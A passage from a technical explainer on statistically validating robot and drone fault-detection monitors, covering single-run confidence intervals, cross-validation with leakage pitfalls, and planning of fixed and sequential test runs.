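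Suppose the team replays the recording through a second monitor, which misses the dragging brake. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the faults on which the monitors disagree. If the monitors were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that caught the fault in any disagreement. A single disagreement must favour one monitor or the other, so the two-sided p-value is 1. The team would need at least six disagreements, all favouring the same monitor, to get a p-value below 5%. If both monitors catch the fault, there is no disagreement to test.

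In a Bayesian calculation, how strongly the result favors the first monitor depends on how much the two monitors are assumed to differ. With separate uniform priors for the two detection rates, the probability that the first monitor is better rises from 50% to 83%. But those priors allow for one monitor catching nearly everything and the other nearly nothing, and two monitors trained on the same four runs are likely to be more alike. If the team knows that one has a rate of 0.80 and the other 0.75, but not which is which, and their errors are independent, the result raises the probability only to 57%.

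Researchers with much more data have declined to rank systems. *VoLo* (2026), on robots that carry out long handling tasks, tested several versions of its system in 42 real-robot trials each. The confidence intervals overlapped heavily, so the paper reports them without claiming that any version is better. *Physical AI* estimates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 requires about 356 independent trials of each system.

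### Intervals from a single measurement

A run yields measurements as well as a yes or a no. One such measurement is the delay of 30 seconds, and the team may want an interval for the average delay over future faults. The usual method estimates the spread from differences between runs, so it needs at least two runs. But statisticians have found valid intervals for an average that need only one observation.

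Charles Stein posed the problem of building a confidence interval from one observation as an amusing puzzle in a 1965 course at Stanford, according to Portnoy's *Invariance, Optimality, and a 1-Observation Confidence Interval for a Normal Mean* (2019). Wall, Boen and Tweedie refined one solution in *An Effective Confidence Interval for the Mean with Samples of Size One and Two* (2001). The standard method assumes that the measurement X comes from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. The analyst picks a value A before seeing the data, and the interval's width is proportional to the distance between X and A.

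Rodríguez, in *Confidence Intervals From One Observation*, gives a short proof that the interval X ± 5|X − A| contains the true mean at least 90% of the time. The interval fails only if X falls more than five times as far from the mean as from A. This is unlikely when the spread is small compared with the distance from A to the mean, because X stays near the mean and rarely gets close to A. It is also unlikely when the spread is large, because X could fall almost anywhere and seldom falls in the small region around A. The chance of failure is highest, at 10%, when the spread is about as large as the distance from A to the mean.

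The 95% confidence interval is wider. When X is larger than A, it runs from A − 9.15(X − A) to A + 10.15(X − A), according to Gerard (2026) in *Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters*. Gerard applies it to 'Oumuamua, the first known object from outside the solar system, which had a speed of 26.4 km/s relative to the Sun before the Sun's gravity affected it. Astronomers had predicted an average of 25 km/s before anyone had seen such an object. With A = 25, the interval for the average speed of all such objects is 12.2 to 39.2 km/s. With A = 0, it would have been −242 to 268 km/s.

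The method keeps its 95% guarantee for any A chosen in advance, but the interval is narrow enough to be useful only if A turns out to be close to X. Gerard also found that one object shows little about the spread. Two more objects have since arrived, at 32.3 and 58.0 km/s. With all three, the same approach gives an interval of 6.6 to 64.3 km/s, more than twice as wide as with one.

For the invented monitor, a guess of 20 seconds gives an interval of −72 to 122 seconds for the average delay. Delays can't be negative, so the average is probably between zero and about two minutes if delays follow a normal distribution. For the average share of fault windows flagged, a guess of 80% gives an interval of −12% to 182%, which includes every possible share.

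A better guess would narrow the interval, but the assumption about the distribution then matters more. Suppose the team guesses 88%. The observed 90% gives an interval of about 70% to 108%. If the monitor really flags 90% of fault windows in half of all runs and 10% in the other half, the true average is 50%, and the interval misses it whenever the team tests on a good run. The "95%" interval would then be right half the time. Two extensions apply the method more widely, but neither makes an estimate from a single run precise. Rodríguez describes a version that needs no normal distribution, X ± 9|X − A| for 90% confidence, but it still requires a symmetric distribution with a single peak. *Valid confidence intervals for μ,σ when there is only one observation available* (Portnoy and DasGupta, 2022) extends the theory to bounded quantities, such as a share between 0 and 1.

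### What one run can settle

One run can prove some claims and refute others. A detection shows that the monitor can catch a dragging brake, which nobody knew before the test if all earlier runs were normal. This holds only if the alarm was a response to the fault and not a coincidental false alarm. The chance of a false alarm falling within the one-minute deadline is about 4% at 2.4 false alarms an hour, and 20% at the upper limit of 13.4 an hour. But the monitor flagged 270 windows in a row, whereas its false alarm lasted only three, so coincidence is a poor explanation. Releasing the brake and seeing the alarm stop would have been further evidence against it.

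A single counterexample disproves any claim that something never happens. The invented run disproves the claim that the monitor never raises false alarms. If the deadline were 20 seconds, the run would also disprove the claim that the monitor never misses a dragging brake. No number of successful runs could prove either claim.

One run is also a good test of whether the software works as a whole. The sensors have to deliver data in the right format, the monitor has to compute scores fast enough, and the alarm has to stop the robot. Defects in this chain often affect every run, and those should show up in the first, but a defect that affects one run in ten has a 90% chance of not appearing in a single run.

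Finally, the team has a second-by-second record of the run, which can help it find the cause of a problem. If the three false-alarm windows coincided with the robot crossing a metal threshold plate, the team has a possible cause that it could not have found from a confidence interval, though it would need more runs to confirm it.

### When the physics is well understood

An engineer might object that these statistics ignore what people know about how machines work. A dragging brake makes the motor work harder and draw more current, and the monitor reads that current. If the physics guarantees that every dragging brake produces a large rise in current, one successful test should be enough to confirm that the system works.

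The argument is sound in some cases. Rodríguez gives the example of measuring a desk with a ruler marked in centimetres. The owner already knows roughly how long the desk is and how finely the ruler can be read. One reading is enough for most purposes because readings are known to vary little. Similarly, if a team has good evidence that runs hardly differ in the respect that matters, one run can stand for many. That evidence comes from earlier work, and the test run only checks that nothing has gone badly wrong.

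For a learned monitor, the weak point is usually the last step, where the network scores the signal. Physics explains how the brake affects the current, but not how a neural network will score that current. A missing wing has an obvious effect on how a glider flies, but nobody could have predicted from that effect that the monitor off Mallorca would also give high scores to normal flight at unfamiliar pitch settings.

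The argument is stronger if the team can show that the score always rises with the amount of drag. The team could then test the weakest drag covered by the claim, under the conditions that make it hardest to detect, and argue that the monitor would catch any stronger drag. A simple rule such as "stop if the current exceeds 5 amps" has this property by construction. For a neural network, the team has to check it, because a network trained only on normal data may respond in unexpected ways to readings far outside that data. The team could, for instance, add increasing amounts of simulated drag to many recorded runs and see whether the score always rises.

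A precise prediction from physics can also make a single run more informative. Suppose that, under a model of the brake and the monitor, the alarm had a 95% chance of coming between 28 and 32 seconds after the fault. Under a rival view that the alarm is equally likely at any moment in the five minutes, the chance is 1.3%. An alarm at 30 seconds then favours the model by about 71 to 1, compared with 1.9 to 1 for a detection alone. Single experiments in physics can be convincing for this reason. The team has to write the prediction down before the test, and a success supports the model only against rivals that predicted something else. If the model leaves out wet floors, the result is not evidence about them.

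If a team is so sure of the physics that it would dismiss a missed detection as a fluke, a successful detection can't support its view either, and the test only checks the wiring.

### What 22 flights add

The drone study *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* shows how much the intervals shrink with more runs. Its monitor learns during the flight how the aircraft responds to commands, and raises an alarm when the response differs sharply from its prediction. Of the 22 test flights, 17 had a fault and five were normal. The monitor handled 19 flights correctly. In one of the other three, it raised the alarm before the fault occurred, which the researchers count as both a false alarm and a miss.

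| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All flights handled correctly, 19 of 22 | 86% | 65% to 97% |
| Faults detected, 15 of 17 | 88% | 64% to 98.5% |
| Engine failures detected, 7 of 7 | 100% | 59% to 100% |
| Normal flights with a false alarm, 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| Combined rudder and aileron fault detected, 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |

The study reports precision and recall of 88.23%, but the interval for faults detected is 35 percentage points wide. Seventeen faults are still enough to rule out a detection rate of 50% for this mix of faults, which a single fault could not do. The researchers chose the mix, however. Seven of the 17 faults were engine failures, and the monitor caught all of them, so a fleet with fewer engine failures and more stuck control surfaces might have a lower detection rate. All the flights also used the same type of aircraft,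 and the intervals are calculated as if the flights were independent.

The 22 flights lasted 29 minutes in total, about as long as the invented robot's single patrol.

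## Testing generalisation by holding out each run, site or fault type

The inspection robot's team made eight runs but tested its monitor on only one. With leave-one-run-out, the team could test on all eight. It would train on seven runs, test on the remaining one, and repeat this until each run had been the test run.

Only the last run in the invented data contained a fault, so rotating through the runs would give eight results on false alarms but only one on detection. Suppose instead that the team had engaged the brake for the last five minutes of every run. The first 25 minutes of each run could then be used for training or calibration, and the whole run could be used for testing when that run is held out.

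For each run in turn, the team takes four steps:

1. Set the run aside with all its windows.
2. Train a new monitor on the normal part of four of the other runs, and set the alarm threshold from the normal part of the remaining three. A rule fixed in advance, such as date order, decides which runs do which job.
3. Score the held-out run once, noting whether the alarm came in time and whether there were false alarms.
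4. Put that monitor away and move on to the next run.

Afterwards the team lists all eight results. Suppose the monitor caught the fault in seven runs and missed it in the only run on a wet floor. Reporting only the 87.5% average would hide the wet-floor miss, which is the most useful clue. The average also depends on the weighting, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer point out in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026). Pooling all the windows gives long runs more weight, while averaging one score per run weights every run equally.

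*HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* held out each of its 18 drone flights in turn and trained on the other 17. The area under the ROC curve was 0.919 for propeller blades with 10% damage and 0.803 for blades with 5% damage. The paper could not do the same with a second dataset, PADRE, because it has only one healthy configuration, and holding that out would have left no healthy data to train on.

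### Repeating every choice in every round

The second step is easy to get wrong because training involves more than fitting a network. Baygin and colleagues say that in each round, the team must relearn everything it learns from data, using only that round's training runs. This includes scaling the sensor values, filling gaps, selecting sensors, deciding when to stop training and setting the threshold. The team can apply a fixed conversion, such as degrees to radians, beforehand because it doesn't depend on the data.

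Their constructed example shows how much selecting features before cross-validation can inflate accuracy. It has 60 cases with random labels and 10,000 features of pure noise, so no valid method can do better than chance. An analyst who uses all 60 cases to pick the most promising features and then cross-validates gets 93.3% accuracy. Picking the features afresh within each round of cross-validation lowers it to 51.7%.

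Scaling is a milder case. If the team scales motor temperature by its average over all eight runs, including the test run, an unusually hot test day raises that average and so looks slightly less unusual. Baygin and colleagues expect such effects to be small in large, uniform datasets, but eight runs on eight different days make a small, varied dataset.

A team that compares several designs needs a second rotation inside the first, which is called nested cross-validation. Suppose it has eight runs and ten candidate network designs. For each held-out run, the team rotates through the other seven to find the best design, retrains that design on all seven, and scores it once on the held-out run. This takes 8 × (7 × 10 + 1) = 568 training sessions. The team may choose different designs in different rounds, so the eight results apply to its method of producing a monitor, not to any one design.

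Nesting only works for choices that software can repeat in each round. If an engineer looks through all eight recordings and decides that motor current is the signal to watch, that decision carries into every round, so every held-out run has already influenced the monitor.

Baygin and colleagues suggest shuffling the labels and rerunning the entire procedure to catch some hidden mistakes. With shuffled labels, the procedure should perform no better than chance. If it still does well, information about the test runs is probably reaching the training.

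### Why the interval for seven out of eight is approximate

For seven detections in eight runs, the exact binomial method gives a 95% interval of 47% to 99.7%. That is much narrower than the 2.5% to 100% from one detection in one run, but the method assumes eight independent tests of a single monitor. The team has tested eight monitors once each, and any two of them share six of the seven runs used to build each. One odd run that makes a network insensitive to drag can affect seven of the eight monitors, so their results will tend to rise or fall together.

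A short calculation shows why the results can't reveal how large this effect is. Let v be the variance of one run's result and c the covariance between the results of two runs. The variance of the average over n runs is

v/n + (n−1)c/n

The usual estimate divides the spread of the n results around their own average by n. A shift that moves all the results together doesn't add to this spread, which is v − c on average. The usual estimate therefore averages (v − c)/n, which is too small by exactly c. One rotation isn't enough to estimate c, just as one run isn't enough to estimate ρ.

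Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimate of this variance from a single round of cross-validation is unbiased in general. For example, if the true detection rate is 87.5% and the correlation between results is 0.1, the standard error of the average is about 15 percentage points, but the usual formula gives about 11. The average of the eight results is then only as precise as an average of about 4.7 independent ones.

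Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a case with 90 observations and 1,000 variables. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10% rate.

They also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, a cross-validated score estimates the average error of models trained on many datasets of the same kind better than it estimates the error of the one model trained on the available data. Simulations with logistic regression showed a similar but weaker pattern. The robot team would probably train a ninth monitor on all eight runs and install that one. The rotation suggests how well such monitors do on average, but nobody has tested the ninth. It may be a little better than the other eight because it is trained on slightly more data, or it may happen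 to be worse.

Bates and colleagues propose a remedy that is also called nested cross-validation, though its purpose differs from that of the nested cross-validation used to choose a design. The analyst sets aside part of the data, cross-validates on the rest, and compares the resulting estimate with the error on the held-out part. The analyst repeats this over many random splits, averages the squared gaps, and subtracts the portion due to the held-out set's small size. The result shows how far cross-validated estimates tend to be from the true error. In most of their experiments, confidence intervals based on this result missed the true error about as often as intended. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) reports the same improvement for models of survival time.

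However, Bates and colleagues found that even the corrected intervals performed poorly with only 50 observations and 500 variables, and the team has just eight runs. The correction also needs the variance within each held-out part, which is undefined if the part is a single run. The team could hold out two runs at a time, but a variance estimated from two values is close to useless.

Repeating the rotation with new random seeds doesn't help either. It shows how much the results depend on chance in training, but the team still has only eight runs. For a team this small, the sensible course is to report the exact interval, say that it is probably too narrow, and show the eight results it is based on.

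### When related windows fall on both sides of the split

A common shortcut is to pool the windows from all runs, shuffle them, and use 80% for training and 20% for testing. If the 14,400 windows in the invented example were split this way, about 96% of the test windows would have at least one immediate neighbour, recorded a second earlier or later, in the training set. A network can do well on such a test by memorising those neighbours. This is a form of data leakage, in which the training data contain information that the monitor won't have in use.

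The best measurements of the effect come from research on people wearing motion sensors. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab, 2019) used recordings of 17 people doing 33 fitness exercises. When whole people were held out instead of random windows, the best classifier's F1 fell from about 0.99 to 0.89. That classifier labels a window by finding the most similar training windows, which under a random split usually come from the same person. Two simpler classifiers, which can't memorise individual windows, scored about the same either way. With overlapping windows, random splitting inflated the better classifiers' scores by about 16%.

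In *Too Good To Be True*, Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023) compared the two kinds of split on three datasets, two from body-worn sensors and one from motion and door sensors in a home. The drop was by far the largest on the home data, where holding out whole days reduced balanced accuracy from 92.9% to 60.1%. The body-worn sensor datasets had only two test people each, so the size of their drops is uncertain. The paper also lists 18 studies from 2017 to 2023 that combined sliding windows with random splits.

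*Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* (*JMIR AI*, 2026) analysed 623 hops by 72 people who had had knee surgery, to tell from the movement whether each person feared another injury. One classifier reached an accuracy of 0.91 when hops from the same person could be in both the training and test sets, but 0.66 when the researchers held out one person at a time. Half of the people were fearful, so guessing would score about 0.5.

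Even 0.66 may be too high. The researchers chose their ten input features from a single ranking before cross-validation began. They argue that the comparison is fair because every method used the same ten, but if the ranking drew on all 72 people, each held-out person's data had already influenced the choice of features.

The closest equivalent for machines is diagnosing faulty bearings from their vibrations. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when the test bearings were new to the model. It also reviews 18 papers published in 2025. The data split was random in eight, by operating condition (such as load) in nine, and unexplained in one. All but one of the 18 papers reported results above 97%.

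*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) tests models that identify a drone's type from its radio signals. F1 was 0.739 when segments were split at random between the training and test sets, and 0.527 when all segments of a file stayed in the same set. The ROC area barely changed for the easier task of detecting whether a drone was present, although some background recordings still leaked between the two sets.

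| Data | Score | Related windows on both sides | Whole groups held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness exercises, 17 people | F1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Body-worn sensors, 9 people | Balanced accuracy | 90.9% | 85.5% |
| Body-worn sensors, 10 people | Balanced accuracy | 97.6% | 85.5% |
| Motion and door sensors in a home, by day | Balanced accuracy | 92.9% | 60.1% |
| Hops after knee surgery, 72 people | Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.66 |
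| Drone type from radio signals | F1 | 0.739 | 0.527 |
| Drone presence from radio signals | ROC area | 0.985 | 0.978 |

These drops may not all be due to leakage, because holding out a bearing also removes it from training, and a model trained on fewer bearings may simply be worse. To rule this out, Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model the same and compared test sets. They simulated 48 bearings, each with its own signature unrelated to any fault, and the best possible accuracy was 90.3%. A logistic regression scored above that limit on new samples from bearings it had trained on, which is possible only by recognising the bearings. On unseen bearings, a simple decision tree did better than the regression once there were at least four training bearings. Leakage had therefore favoured the worse model, and could lead a team to choose the wrong monitor.

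How much information a split leaks also depends on how the labels are assigned. In the hop study, each person had a single fear label, so identifying the person was enough to predict it. Similarly, if a drone flies a whole flight with a damaged propeller, identifying the flight is enough to predict the fault. If each run has both normal and faulty periods, as in the invented example, identifying the run doesn't reveal which windows are faulty, but nearby training windows from the same period can still reveal a test window's label.

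A monitor trained only on normal data can't memorise faults, but leakage can still make its false-alarm rate look too low. If the training set includes part of a test run's normal driving, it already covers that day's floor and lighting, so the monitor may raise fewer false alarms on that run than it would on a new patrol.

Random windows don't suit a claim about a new flight, but *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of models that predict a tiny drone's motion, notes that they can suit some claims about filling gaps within a recording.

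With one long recording, a team can at least train on the earlier part and test on the later one. *AeroTSBoost* (2026), a detector of anomalies in drone flight logs, splits its data by time. The basic version of this split leaves no gap at the boundary, so the paper claims only that it reduces leakage between neighbouring windows. A gap longer than the time over which windows are correlated would remove most of that leakage, but both parts would still come from the same run.

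### What to hold out for a wider claim

Leave-one-run-out testing supports claims about new runs under the same range of conditions. To support a broader claim, the team has to hold out whatever will be new when the monitor is in use.

| Claim about | Held out together in each round | What could leak otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A new site | All runs at that site | Floor, layout, lighting |
| A new vehicle | All runs of that vehicle | Sensor offsets, wear, motor noise |
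| New weather | All runs in that weather, at every site | Grip, glare, temperature |
| A new fault type | All examples of that fault | The fault's pattern in the sensor data |

A test that changes one condition measures generalisation only to that condition. The bearing papers that split their data by load tested each bearing under a new load, but the same bearings were also in the training data. Testing a robot in rain after training on its dry-weather runs doesn't show whether the monitor would work on another robot. If all the rainy runs took place at one site, the team can't separate the effect of rain from the effect of the site.

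A claim about a new vehicle at a new site requires training runs that use neither the test run's vehicle nor its site. Three vehicles and three sites give nine combinations, and testing on one of them leaves only four for training.

Recording the same units under more conditions does not replace recording more units. The Paderborn University dataset contains recordings of each bearing under four combinations of speed, load and force, yet Vieira and colleagues reached an average ROC area of only 0.80 on unseen bearings, with large differences between splits. They attribute this to the small number of distinct bearings in training. When they varied that number on another dataset while keeping the amount of training the same, scores rose with the number of bearings. Collecting data from more sites may therefore improve the monitor as well as the test.

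#### Why two sites say little about a third

With two sites, the team can train a monitor at one and test it at the other, then swap. Neither monitor can learn how sites differ, because each is trained at only one. If the monitors flag 90% of fault windows at the first site and 80% at the second, the average is 85%. Assuming independent and normally distributed results, the standard 95% interval for the average over all sites is 85% plus or minus 64 points. The interval for the result at one new site is 85% plus or minus 110 points, which covers every possible value.

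The ranking argument behind the alarm threshold also applies to sites. If a fixed monitor is used at three exchangeable sites, the third has a one in three chance of being the worst, so two good results can't rule out a much worse third. Baygin and colleagues similarly say that leaving out each of three hospitals in turn gives three valuable tests but can't precisely describe the range of all hospitals.

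The gauge-reading robot with clips from two sites is in this position, and so is anyone who uses the Case Western Reserve University bearing dataset, which contains only two healthy bearings. Vieira and colleagues could only train on one and test on the other, then swap them.

### A test on other people's drones

In *RESAM*, Al Islam, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested monitors on flight logs from aircraft the team had never flown. The team, at the University of Notre Dame, collected 670 flight logs from 23 of its own drones and annotated a sample of the logs. It trained one set of autoencoders on normal logs for each of three problems: excessive vibration, loss of control over the drone's attitude (its tilt and heading), and electrical interference with the compass. The test logs came from people who had posted them on a discussion forum to ask what had gone wrong. The tests used 46 logs for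 vibration and attitude, 24 of them with anomalies, and 20 for the compass.

This is a much harder test than holding out one of the team's own flights, because the pilots, places and individual aircraft were all new. F1 ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across seven sensor signals and averaged 0.81. Simple threshold rules, based mostly on the flight controller's documentation, averaged 0.57.

For two of the three vibration signals, the monitor found every anomaly, but about a third of what it flagged was normal. One possible reason is that Al Islam and colleagues set each threshold at the largest error on the training data instead of using separate calibration runs. Another is that other people's drones vibrate differently from the team's own. A test on held-out flights of the team's drones would help distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. The validation set was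 a random fifth of the overlapping training windows, so it can't substitute for new flights.

The forum logs are not a random sample of flights either. People post logs when something has gone wrong, and the team kept only cases with a clear diagnosis. All the drones ran ArduPilot flight control software. The team had also read the forum to learn which sensor signals reveal each problem, so the test covers new aircraft with familiar kinds of fault.

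### Faults that nobody induced

In the same forum research, Al Islam and colleagues sorted 211 reported problems into 15 types. Six types, covering 36 of the reports, were missing from the documentation's lists of common failures. A team that had induced every fault on those lists would still have tested none of these six types.

A team can measure how a monitor handles an unfamiliar fault by holding out one fault type at a time. It removes every example of that type from training, tuning and threshold setting, and then tests on it. The normal data in the test must also come from held-out runs. Holding out fault types is also necessary for a monitor trained only on normal data if known faults influenced its design, for example if the team chose the sensors or the window length because they made a dragging brake stand out.

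Results for one fault type can be a poor guide to another. Vieira and colleagues tested a network on four kinds of bearing damage, using bearings it had not seen. With the thresholds set to catch 90% of each kind, the average false-positive rate was between 6.5% and 9.1% for damage to the inner ring, the outer ring and the balls. For damage to the cage that holds the balls, it was 46.3%, even though the network had trained on other damaged cages. Someone who had tested only the first three kinds would have had no reason to expect such a high rate.

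Induced faults may also differ from natural ones of the same type. The Paderborn dataset includes some bearings damaged artificially, with tools, and others worn out in accelerated life tests. Models trained on the artificial damage did poorly on the natural damage, so Vieira and colleagues left the artificial cases out. Similarly, a brake that an engineer engages at a chosen moment differs from one that seizes over a month.

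Even a monitor that passes on every held-out fault type has been tested only on faults that someone thought of or noticed. A confidence bound can't extend to unknown faults, because no one can draw a fair sample of them. Some faults may not affect the signals the monitor receives. If the inspection robot's monitor reads only motor current and wheel speed, a cracked camera lens won't change its score. When a monitor looks for specific faults, Vieira and colleagues advise treating the lack of an alarm as the absence of known faults, not as proof that the system is healthy.

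### One untouched run or rotation

Holding out each run in turn gives the robot team eight results from a small set of runs instead of one, and shows how much they vary. Marc Ho's two held-out runs of the swimming robot gave opposite impressions of the same monitor, a difference that testing on only one of them would have hidden.

An untouched run tests the exact monitor the team will install, including its threshold. It also tests choices made by hand, provided nobody looked at the run while making them. It is the better choice when engineers have spent months adjusting the design, when training is impractical to repeat eight times, or when the run comes from a new site that the rotation doesn't include. Rotation is better when the team has few runs, software makes nearly all the choices, and the question is whether the method works at all.

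A team can also do both, rotating through seven runs to develop the monitor, then training on all seven and testing once on the eighth. Suppose the rotation gives a detection rate of 87.5%, which is either accurate or inflated by leakage from a true 50%. A miss on the eighth run would favour leakage by 4 to 1, while a detection would favour the rate being accurate by only 1.75 to 1. The untouched run is a weak check, but it can reveal mistakes that the rotation repeats in every round.

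The team then has to decide whether to retrain on all eight runs before installing the monitor. Retraining adds one run of data, which may help noticeably when there are so few, but it produces a monitor that nobody has tested. If the team keeps the tested monitor unchanged, each later run with a fault is a new test of it. Because none of these later runs is used to train the monitor, the exact binomial method applies directly to their results, as long as the runs are independent.

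## Planning further experiments

The invented team's monitor detected the only dragging brake it was tested on, and the team now wants to test it on more. The team keeps the monitor, the alarm threshold and the one-minute deadline unchanged so that all the results apply to the same monitor. The number of runs the team needs depends mainly on the detection rate it wants to claim.

### How many faults the monitor must detect

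The simplest plan is to induce one fault in each of n independent runs and make the claim only if the monitor catches them all. The lower bound for a perfect score is 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. Setting it equal to R, the detection rate to be claimed, and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R), rounded up

A monitor with a true rate of r passes with probability rⁿ, which gives the last two columns of the table.

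| Claimed detection rate | Faults, all detected | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.99 | If it is 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 75% | 97% |
| 95% | 59 | 55% | 94% |
| 99% | 299 | 5% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | almost zero | 5% |

When R is close to 1, the formula gives about 3/(1 − R), so each extra nine in R (going from 0.99 to 0.999, for example) multiplies the number of faults needed by about ten. At one run per working day, testing 59 faults takes 12 weeks and testing 2,995 takes more than 11 years.

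The power of a plan is the chance that a monitor will pass the test if the claim about it is true. A monitor that catches 99% of faults is well above a 95% target, but it has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 faults in the test. The team could therefore spend 12 weeks testing a good monitor and still fail to support the claim. If that risk is too high, the team can make a weaker claim that requires only the 29-fault test, which the same monitor has a 75% chance of passing.

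### Allowing for misses

Another way to raise the power is to allow a few misses and make more runs. If the plan allows c misses, n has to be large enough that a monitor with a rate of exactly R would have c or fewer misses at most 5% of the time. For a claim of 95%, the plans are:

| Misses allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.99 | If it is 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 17% |
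| 1 | 93 | 76% | 23% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 28% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 32% |

A monitor with a true rate of 97% is above the 95% threshold, but it fails each of the four plans more often than not. It would take roughly 600 runs to have an 80% chance of showing that such a monitor exceeds the threshold.

The team has to choose a row of the table before it starts. Suppose it plans 59 runs, sees one miss, and extends the test to 93 runs because the table allows one miss in 93. A monitor with a true rate of 95% then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from just under 5% to 7.5%. If the team is willing to extend again to 124 runs after a second miss, the probability rises to 9.3%.

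### Spending a budget of ten runs

Many field teams can do only about ten runs. If the monitor catches all ten faults, the lower bound on its detection rate is 74%. If it misses one, the bound is 61%. These bounds hold only for the conditions sampled in the runs, so the team also has to decide which conditions to test.

Suppose the team wants to estimate the average share of fault windows that the monitor flags across all plants where the robot might work. As in the earlier example, the variances between sites and between runs at a site are each 1 unit. If we ignore window noise, the nested variance formula reduces to 1/S + 1/(SR) for S sites with R runs at each.

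| Plan | Variance from sites | Variance from runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs at one site | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Five runs at each of two sites | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Two runs at each of five sites | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| One run at each of ten sites | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

All four plans use ten runs, so only the number of sites makes a difference. *Physical AI* similarly advises that, in robot learning, testing at more sites may be more useful than retraining with new random seeds when results vary mostly by site.

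One run at each of ten sites has the lowest variance, but it means ten journeys, ten permits and ten set-ups. If opening a site costs C times as much as a run, the best number of runs per site is

R = √(C × run variance / site variance)

If the two variances are equal and a site costs as much as four runs, R is 2. Two runs at each of five sites cost as much as 30 runs. For the same money, the team could make one run at each of six sites, which gives a variance of 0.33, or 26 runs at one site, which gives 1.04. Repeating runs at each site also lets the team separate variation between sites from variation between runs at the same site, which it can't do with only one run per site.

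### Stopping early without cheating

The ordinary formulas assume that the data are analyzed only once, so they don't hold if a test is extended after a miss. A sequential test allows repeated analysis while keeping the overall error rate fixed. Recent robotics work mostly uses such tests to compare control policies, the learned programs that decide how a robot moves.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test for comparing two policies. The evaluator first chooses an error rate, such as 5%, and a maximum number of runs for each policy. Software then works out which pairs of success counts justify stopping after each number of runs. It includes as many pairs as it can while limiting the chance of stopping wrongly when the policies are equally good. That chance may grow by at most the same small amount with each run,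 and its total may not exceed the chosen error rate. All of this happens before the first run, so during the experiment the evaluator only has to look up the current counts.

The researchers applied the test to completed experiments to see when it would have stopped.

| Comparison | Success rates | Runs made per policy | STEP would have stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towel folding, early and late in training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
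| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
| Carrot on a plate, more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Aubergine in a basket, simulated | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, simulated | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The ranges come from setting the maximum at 50, 200 or 500 runs, and they show that a generous maximum has little downside. Snyder and colleagues also report savings of up to 32% relative to older sequential tests. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 runs per policy, compared with 554 and 578 for two older tests and 1,500 for a fixed plan.

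Sequential testing saves most when the difference is large. The carrot comparison remained undecided after 100 runs with each set of objects, and the researchers estimate that a confident answer would take about 500. The estimate in *Physical AI* of 356 runs per policy to tell 60% from 70% is of the same order. It follows from the standard formula

n = (1.96 √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3))² / 0.1²

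where 1.96 sets the error rate at 5%, 0.84 sets the power at 80%, and 0.65 is the average of the two rates. Halving the gap roughly quadruples n.

A successor, N-SCORE, uses graded scores instead of pass or fail, so a robot that completes five of six steps gets more credit than one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe how it works. The evidence that the new policy is better starts at 1. After each pair of runs, the evaluator multiplies it by

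1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier results. The test stops when the evidence reaches 20, for an error rate of 1 in 20. If the new policy is no better, r₁ − r₀ is zero or negative on average, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality says that a positive quantity that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often anyone checks.

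On five physical tasks with a fixed plan of 500 runs, N-SCORE needed 286 runs and STEP needed 376. On five simulated tasks with a fixed plan of 2,000 runs, N-SCORE needed 598 and STEP needed 1,280. Most of the gain came from using graded scores rather than pass-or-fail results. An older sequential method that used graded scores needed about as many runs as N-SCORE, 260 physical and 604 simulated, and N-SCORE was slightly slower than STEP on pass-or-fail results.

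The invented team can use the same reasoning to test its one monitor sequentially. To show a rate above 95%, it can multiply the evidence by 0.99/0.95 after each detection and by 0.01/0.05 after each miss. These factors average exactly 1 if the true rate is 95%, and less if it is lower. The evidence reaches the passing threshold of 20 after 73 detections in a row, compared with 59 under the fixed plan, but a miss doesn't end the test. With one miss, the team needs 113 runs in total. A monitor with a true rate of 99% would need about 120 runs on average, and it would always pass eventually if the team could keep running experiments.

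Both published tests assume that runs are independent, and stopping early makes the result depend more on that assumption. If a test ends after eight runs, they may all come from a single afternoon and share the same conditions.

### What changes when the subject is a monitor

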